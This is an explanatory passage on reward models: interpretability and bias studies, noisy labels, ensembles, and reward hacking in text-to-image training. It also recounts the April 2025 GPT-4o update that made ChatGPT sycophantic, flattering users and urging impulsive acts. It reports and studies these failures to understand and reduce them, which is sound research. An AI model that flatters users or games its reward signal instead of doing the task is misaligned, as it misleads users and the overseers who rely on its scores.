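Researchers can also examine a reward model's scores without training a policy. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading open reward models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in its vocabulary as an answer. Some models had vocabularies of 128,000 tokens and others had 256,000.

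Two models from the same developer gave different results. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and words for violence and cruelty lowest. The one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

In at least one case, the reward models had learned to score words according to the question. They scored positive words higher than negative ones as answers about the best thing ever, and lower as answers about the worst, which would be impossible if each word had a fixed score.

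The reward models also made errors that look like the result of scoring single features. They tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For the "worst thing" question, eight of the ten models did this even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was. Some models gave very low scores to words for minorities, such as "homosexuals". In a search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question.

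Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected as unsafe. If those answers were bad because they were abusive, the model should have learned that the effect of these words on the score depends on how the answer uses them. It seems instead to have learned a penalty for the words themselves, much as Delphi seems to have learned a bonus for creating jobs.

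To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Two different models agreed on about 78%. "Black people" came about 200th of some 7,500 items in the human ranking, and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. Some of the disagreement arises because the visitors were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question.

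When the researchers searched for the highest-scoring answers of several tokens, they found many that were ungrammatical and full of emojis. These resemble the images that maximise a face detector's score. A policy under a strong KL penalty would rarely produce such strings, but they show that a reward model can give its highest scores to text very unlike anything a person would write.

### Values inherited from the base model

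A reward model's values depend partly on its base model, the language model that developers fine-tuned to make it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question. They compared words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. These differences reversed for questions about the worst thing.

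The base models already differed in this way before reward training. The researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings, and the gap between them narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. Two models that other developers had trained with a different method still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

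Both models had the same labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between them. Few preference datasets include choices between love and freedom, so the comparisons don't determine which one a model scores higher, and that depends on its pretraining instead. The comparisons also don't determine the score of a combination that never appears in them. Two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well could score that combination differently, and policies trained against them would then learn different behaviour.

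### Labels that the reward model contradicts

Human labels are often inconsistent. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness from its training data. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, compared with 43% for an earlier version trained without this dataset.

To find out whether the model or the labels were at fault, Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with that label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. The researchers conclude that noisy labels are partly responsible. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could have learned the same mistake from similar text, so their agreement does not prove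 the label wrong.

They also estimated how many points the reward model gives for each of 19 features, and found that harmless text scores 2.09 points more than harmful text. Their method assigns each feature one fixed effect, so it would average out any interaction between features. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with people, which suggests that it relies on a single spurious feature.

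*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits answers to test explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another. A language model suggests a behaviour that might explain the difference. A second step adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. For one reward model, GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests 36% of the time, and those of a smaller model trained for the task passed 48% of the time.

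Even the trained explainer's suggestions failed at least one test about half the time. Some failures must come from wrong guesses or clumsy edits. But if a behaviour helps in one answer and not in the other, its effect depends on the rest of the answer, so some failures may reflect interactions the reward model has learned.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 a new reward signal contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

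OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, "which had looked beneficial individually", may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

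This sounds like an interaction, but a plain weighted sum can produce the same result. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 2 points on the main signal, and the flattering one wins by 3 points on thumbs-up ratings. These are the honest answer's leads under four versions of the training:

| | Main signal at full weight | Main signal at 0.7 weight |
|---|---|---|
| No thumbs-up signal | 2.0 | 1.4 |
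| Thumbs-up signal at 0.5 weight | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering one ahead. The interaction in the lead is −0.1 − 0.5 − 1.4 + 2.0 = 0, so the two effects just add up. The behaviour changes because the policy learns to give whichever answer scores higher. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of sycophancy with each change alone, so it is unclear whether the real effects did more than add up. Either way, testing the changes one at a time would have missed the problem.

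The thumbs-up ratings are also bad labels. They may accurately record what pleased people at that moment, but OpenAI says they can favour more agreeable answers. If users also reward agreement when they are about to do something reckless, their ratings have the same fault as those from raters who were persuaded that a harmful plan was good.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. This user trial had much the same weakness as the reward signal, since both measured whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

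### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with groups of five proxies, trained on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the five scores in three ways. The first takes the average and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

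score = average − λ × variance

Suppose four proxies give an answer 4 points and the fifth gives it −1. The average is 3 and the variance is 4, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance leaves a score of 1. A second answer that gets 2 from all five has zero variance, so its score stays at 2. Averaging ranks the first answer higher, while the two cautious methods rank the second higher.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single proxies. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was about 75%. The cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in either case, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to avoid over-optimisation, while a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times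 as large, which noticeably reduced the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarisation models, for example, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different outputs more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

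Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both beat single models, but neither kind stopped the policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the policy was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for quality, and chatbot answers became formulaic. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, unbiased, independent errors cancel out but shared errors remain.

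An ensemble helps with an unseen combination only if its members extrapolate differently, and they may instead share the same error. If five reward models all follow the additive rule that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved for simple networks, and none has seen the two medicines together, all five will give the pair about the same high score. The variance will be close to zero, so the cautious methods will not penalise the pair.

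### Fresh labels and deliberate counterexamples

Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in their Pong experiments. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit. Training a new reward model at each of k equally spaced stages should raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, the final score would be 0.8 with one reward model and 6.3 with four in succession.

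They did not test this prediction, and the gain is so large mostly because the formula makes generous assumptions. It assumes that each new reward model is as good a guide near the current policy as the first was near the original, and that the distances covered at each stage add up. Fresh labels also can't correct a fault in the labelling itself. More thumbs-up ratings from the same users would have kept favouring agreeable answers.

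A developer can also look for a reward model's errors and train it on them. He et al. collect the behaviours that their explainer finds and pick out those that have nothing to do with quality. They take comparisons from a set of 80,000, rewrite the rejected answer in each to include one such behaviour, and check that the other answer is still better. Fine-tuning the reward model on these pairs reduced reward hacking on the tests they used and largely preserved its general accuracy.

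Training a reward model on answers rewritten one behaviour at a time is a form of adversarial training, like KataGo's training on ring-shaped groups of stones, which stopped known attacks but not new ones. It is well suited to correcting a reward for a single irrelevant feature, such as an apology. To correct a missed interaction between features, someone would first have to find the particular combination that the reward model overrates and then include it in the rewritten answers.

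## Image generators trained on whole-image and part scores

Developers also use reward models to train image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Some rewards score the whole picture, while others check it for one listed object at a time. Two studies from 2026 trained the same generators with each kind of reward alone and with both together.

### Four rewards for one generator

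Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open image generator called Janus-Pro with four different rewards.

The first was HPS (Human Preference Score), a reward model that takes the prompt and the whole image and returns one number. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), its second version learned from 798,000 human preferences over 433,000 image pairs.

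The second was a component-wise scorer that uses Grounding DINO, a network that finds named objects in pictures. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, describe how such a reward works. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and the reward is the share of them that the detector finds. If the prompt gives their positions, the formula becomes

reward = 0.6 × position + 0.4 × share of objects found

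A picture for the prompt "a bird above a scissors" scores 1 if the bird is clearly above the scissors and 0.4 if it is below. The position term is an interaction that the designers added by hand, like "an A with a B" in the shopping problem.

The third reward, ORM, came from a language model that can also read images. Its developers fine-tuned the model to answer "yes" if a picture matches the prompt perfectly and "no" otherwise, and the reward is the probability of "yes". ORM therefore scores the whole picture against the whole prompt, but only for accuracy. The fourth reward combined HPS with the object detector.

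### What each reward distorted

Training with HPS produced over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well as training went on. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000. Training with the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with centred objects, and scores for visual appeal fell. Adding the detector to HPS made training more stable, but the colours stayed unnatural.

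Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade pictures from the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward used in training | Match to prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HPS raised visual appeal but lowered realism. The other rewards did less harm on this test, and the combination improved all three grades. Every reward improved all three grades for the smaller, billion-parameter version. GPT-4o therefore often judged that training helped overall, despite the distortions it caused.

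### Malformed objects under every reward

Under all four rewards, the generators failed to fit parts together correctly. They drew tennis rackets that could not exist, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The last is wrong even if the head and the body are each drawn well.

To find out whether the rewards penalised such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one malformed picture for the same prompt. They counted a tie as half right:

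| Evaluator | Sound picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Added artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The object detector and ORM usually gave the sound and malformed pictures the same score. A bent racket still counts as a racket, so a policy isn't penalized for drawing one. HPS always scored the two pictures differently, but it favored the sound one little more often than chance, so scoring the whole picture did not make it sensitive to whether the picture was coherent. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the sound picture 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290.

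The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text. They asked the model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no" as the reward. To improve the question's wording, a program repeatedly collected its wrong answers, showed them to a language model, requested new instructions and kept the best ones. This took only about 200 labelled pictures.

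Adding this reward to HPS raised the larger generator's realism from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its visual appeal from 0.65 to 0.58. Realism also rose under the other three rewards, by 0.06 to 0.11. How well the images matched the prompt changed little. GPT-4o, not people, assigned these grades, but it played no part in the reward, so the generator had no direct way to learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes.

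ArtifactReward also scores the whole image, but only for one kind of fault. Its success suggests the problem was more that none of the original rewards reliably penalised malformed objects than that such objects were hard to recognise.

### How a whole-image score can ignore relations

HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the score for a picture and a caption is the similarity of the two lists. OpenAI trained CLIP to match each picture in a batch with its caption.

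Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and similar models recognize how the things in a picture are related. They showed each model a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Across 48 relations, CLIP chose correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another model, BLIP, gave the wrong caption in the horse example a probability of 81%. In another test, the wrong caption swapped the descriptions of two things, so that a crouched cat beside an open door became an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP scored 62% on this test and BLIP 88%.

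The researchers call this behaving like a bag of words, because a bag holds the words without their order. They traced the behavior to the training task. If only one picture in a batch shows a horse, the word "horse" is enough to find its caption. A model needs word order only when the batch also contains a caption with the same words arranged differently, and ordinary collections of pictures contain few such captions.

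To check this, they shuffled all the words in the captions of a standard test. BLIP's success rate at finding a picture's caption among thousands fell from 81% to 69%, and CLIP's fell from 50% to 34%. Despite this sizable drop, CLIP still found a third of the captions without word order. So a model trained on complete pictures and captions can have little reason to learn relations, even if its design can represent them.

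Training a reward model on human preferences does not necessarily teach it to judge how the parts of a picture are combined. PickScore, another reward model based on CLIP, learned from about 500,000 comparisons on a public website. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that PickScore tracks visual appeal far more than accuracy, and attributes this to both CLIP's weakness with combinations and the open-ended question that people answered. If two pictures differ in both beauty and arrangement, a vote for one is weak evidence that its arrangement is better.

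The effect on a trained generator is visible in Jiang, Guo and colleagues' results. They trained Janus-Pro with each reward separately and tested how well it followed prompts about colours and positions:

| Reward used in training | Colours | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.206 |
| Human preference model | 0.813 | 0.238 |
| Object detector | 0.742 | 0.304 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.330 |

Training with the preference model improved the generator most on colours and least on positions. Training with the object detector improved positions more, because its scoring included a rule for checking them. But ORM improved positions the most without such a rule, so a whole-outcome evaluator can learn relations if judging them correctly matters in its training.

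Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved CLIP by fine-tuning it with a rearranged copy of each caption as a wrong answer and adding similar pictures to each batch. Average accuracy on relations rose to about 80%. Accuracy on "eating" rose from 57% to 100%, but it stayed at 50% for "to the left of" and "to the right of" and fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models. GPT-5 alters one or more positions in a prompt, an image generator produces a picture from each version, and people check the pairs before the reward model learns from them.

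### Newer evaluators on a four-way test

The *Winoground* benchmark (2022) comes close to the direct test for interactions. Each of its 400 cases has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption fits a different picture. A model gets a case right only if it scores the matching caption higher for each picture and the matching picture higher for each caption.

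A model that added a score for the picture to a score for the caption would never pass, because it would rate the same caption higher for both pictures. Random scores pass one time in six. These are the results for several evaluators, collected from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) and Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*:

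| Evaluator | Cases correct |
|---|---|
| HPS, version 2 | 4.0% |
| PickScore | 6.8% |
| CLIP | 8.8% |
| ImageReward, a preference model not based on CLIP | 12.8% |
| SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer model of CLIP's type | 13.3% |
| Random scores | 16.7% |
| InstructBLIP, asked whether the caption fits | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% |
| People (estimate) | 85.5% |

The three preference models did worse than random scores. An evaluator whose scores were nearly additive would also do worse than random. Models that read the picture and caption together and answer a question did much better.

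Zhu and colleagues argue that the test is too strict. Suppose that each picture belongs with the caption of the same number and a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The interaction is 0.30 − 0.29 − 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.03, which is positive, so the scores reflect the correct pairing of captions and pictures. The model still fails because picture 1 scores higher than picture 2 even for caption 2 (0.29 against 0.27). When Zhu and colleagues counted every case with a positive interaction as correct, SigLIP-B16, a small model of CLIP's type, rose from 10% to 67%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 91%. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, so these figures are not comparable with the estimate for people.

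The lenient measure is fair for testing what a model has learned, but a reward model has to choose between pictures for one prompt. In the example, it would reward picture 1 whichever caption the user typed. CLIP is worse at choosing pictures than captions. It chose the right caption for both pictures in 31% of cases, but the right picture for both captions in only 11%. Guessing would give 25% for each.

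GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the best evaluators of late 2026 may do even better. The specialised reward models that developers commonly use still perform worse. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (November 2026) kept the picture fixed and varied the prompt, so the picture's beauty could not affect the result. It found widely used reward models unreliable at judging composition and the number and position of objects.

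### Preference votes combined with checklists

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a much stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev. In separate runs, they used two preference models, PickScore and one they trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them.

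Training on preference alone gained almost nothing. The generator increasingly left out things requested in the prompt and added generic decoration. As with chatbots, the reward kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single score lets gains in beauty make up for missing content.

They therefore added a rubric. A language model turned each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions, and another model answered them for each picture. If an object was missing, questions about its colour or position counted as "no". The reward was the share of questions answered "yes".

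This checklist encouraged a new fault, the addition of things the prompt hadn't requested. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the shapes but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers added questions that penalised unrequested content, but these flattened backgrounds even where the user had left room for invention. They then used the questions only for prompts that called for strict adherence. Whether an extra detail lowered the score therefore depended on the prompt, which was another interaction the researchers had added by hand.

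Gemini-3.5-flash compared the results with the original generator's pictures on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement:

| Reward used in training | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Checklist only (no preference model) | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| The same, with penalties for additions on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.581 |
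| The same, with hack detectors | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Average of the last two generators | 0.660 | 0.626 |

Training on both the Arena model and the checklist gave 0.589. If their separate effects had added up, the result would have been 0.507 + 0.366 − 0.5 = 0.373. It was higher because each reward limited the damage that the other did alone.

### Two hacks in 205 failures

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator at that stage and found two recurring hacks, meaning ways of raising the score without improving the picture. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

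They wrote a detector for each hack. One checks for garbled text in the picture. The other checks whether the picture looks more photographic than the original generator's version, and applies only when the prompt rules out that style. If either detects a hack, they reduce an above-average preference score to the average and leave a below-average score unchanged, so a score 1.5 standard deviations above average becomes 0 and a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5.

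This veto worked much better than adding the detectors' verdicts as a separate reward, which gave win rates of 0.526 and 0.419. A separate reward gives the generator credit for avoiding hacks even when the picture is otherwise poor, whereas with the veto, avoiding a hack matters only when the picture would have earned a high preference score.

The correction alone did not raise the win rate. The rate rose from 0.642 to 0.660, and from 0.581 to 0.626 with PickScore, when the researchers averaged the weights of the generators trained with and without the detectors. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases. Averaging two versions from the same corrected run gave only 0.644 and 0.561, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. But the researchers did not average two separate runs with identical rewards, so the detectors may not explain it either. On Arena, voters' ratings were 1,133 for the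 original generator, 1,190 for the uncorrected one and 1,202 for the averaged one, with a margin of about 13 points on the last figure.

### Known errors and new ones

With the Arena model, the uncorrected generator clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the corrected one on 234, with 92 in common. After correction, 112 of the old losses were gone and 142 new ones had appeared. Some of this is chance variation between runs, but these counts are not evidence that removing two hacks left a generator with fewer faults overall. The corrected generator won more often through clean text and accuracy, and less often through composition and style.

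Combining whole-image and part scores removes some errors that nobody has catalogued. A checklist written from the prompt can catch a missing object the first time that object is left out, and a preference model can penalise an ugly picture that passes every check. This works when at least one of the scores responds to the fault. Neither HPS nor the object detector reliably penalised malformed objects, so combining them failed too, until Hong and colleagues noticed the problem and built a reward for it. That reward covers a broad class of faults and can catch examples unlike those they labelled, but they had to identify the class first.

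The hack detectors are narrower, and other training runs produce other hacks. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator trained with a different reward model that inserted people nobody asked for and drifted towards anime, almost the opposite of the drift that Ban and colleagues found. A detector for excessive photographic realism would have missed both hacks. When Ban and colleagues trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, the training damaged its ability to draw text, and they had to add another reward to protect that ability.
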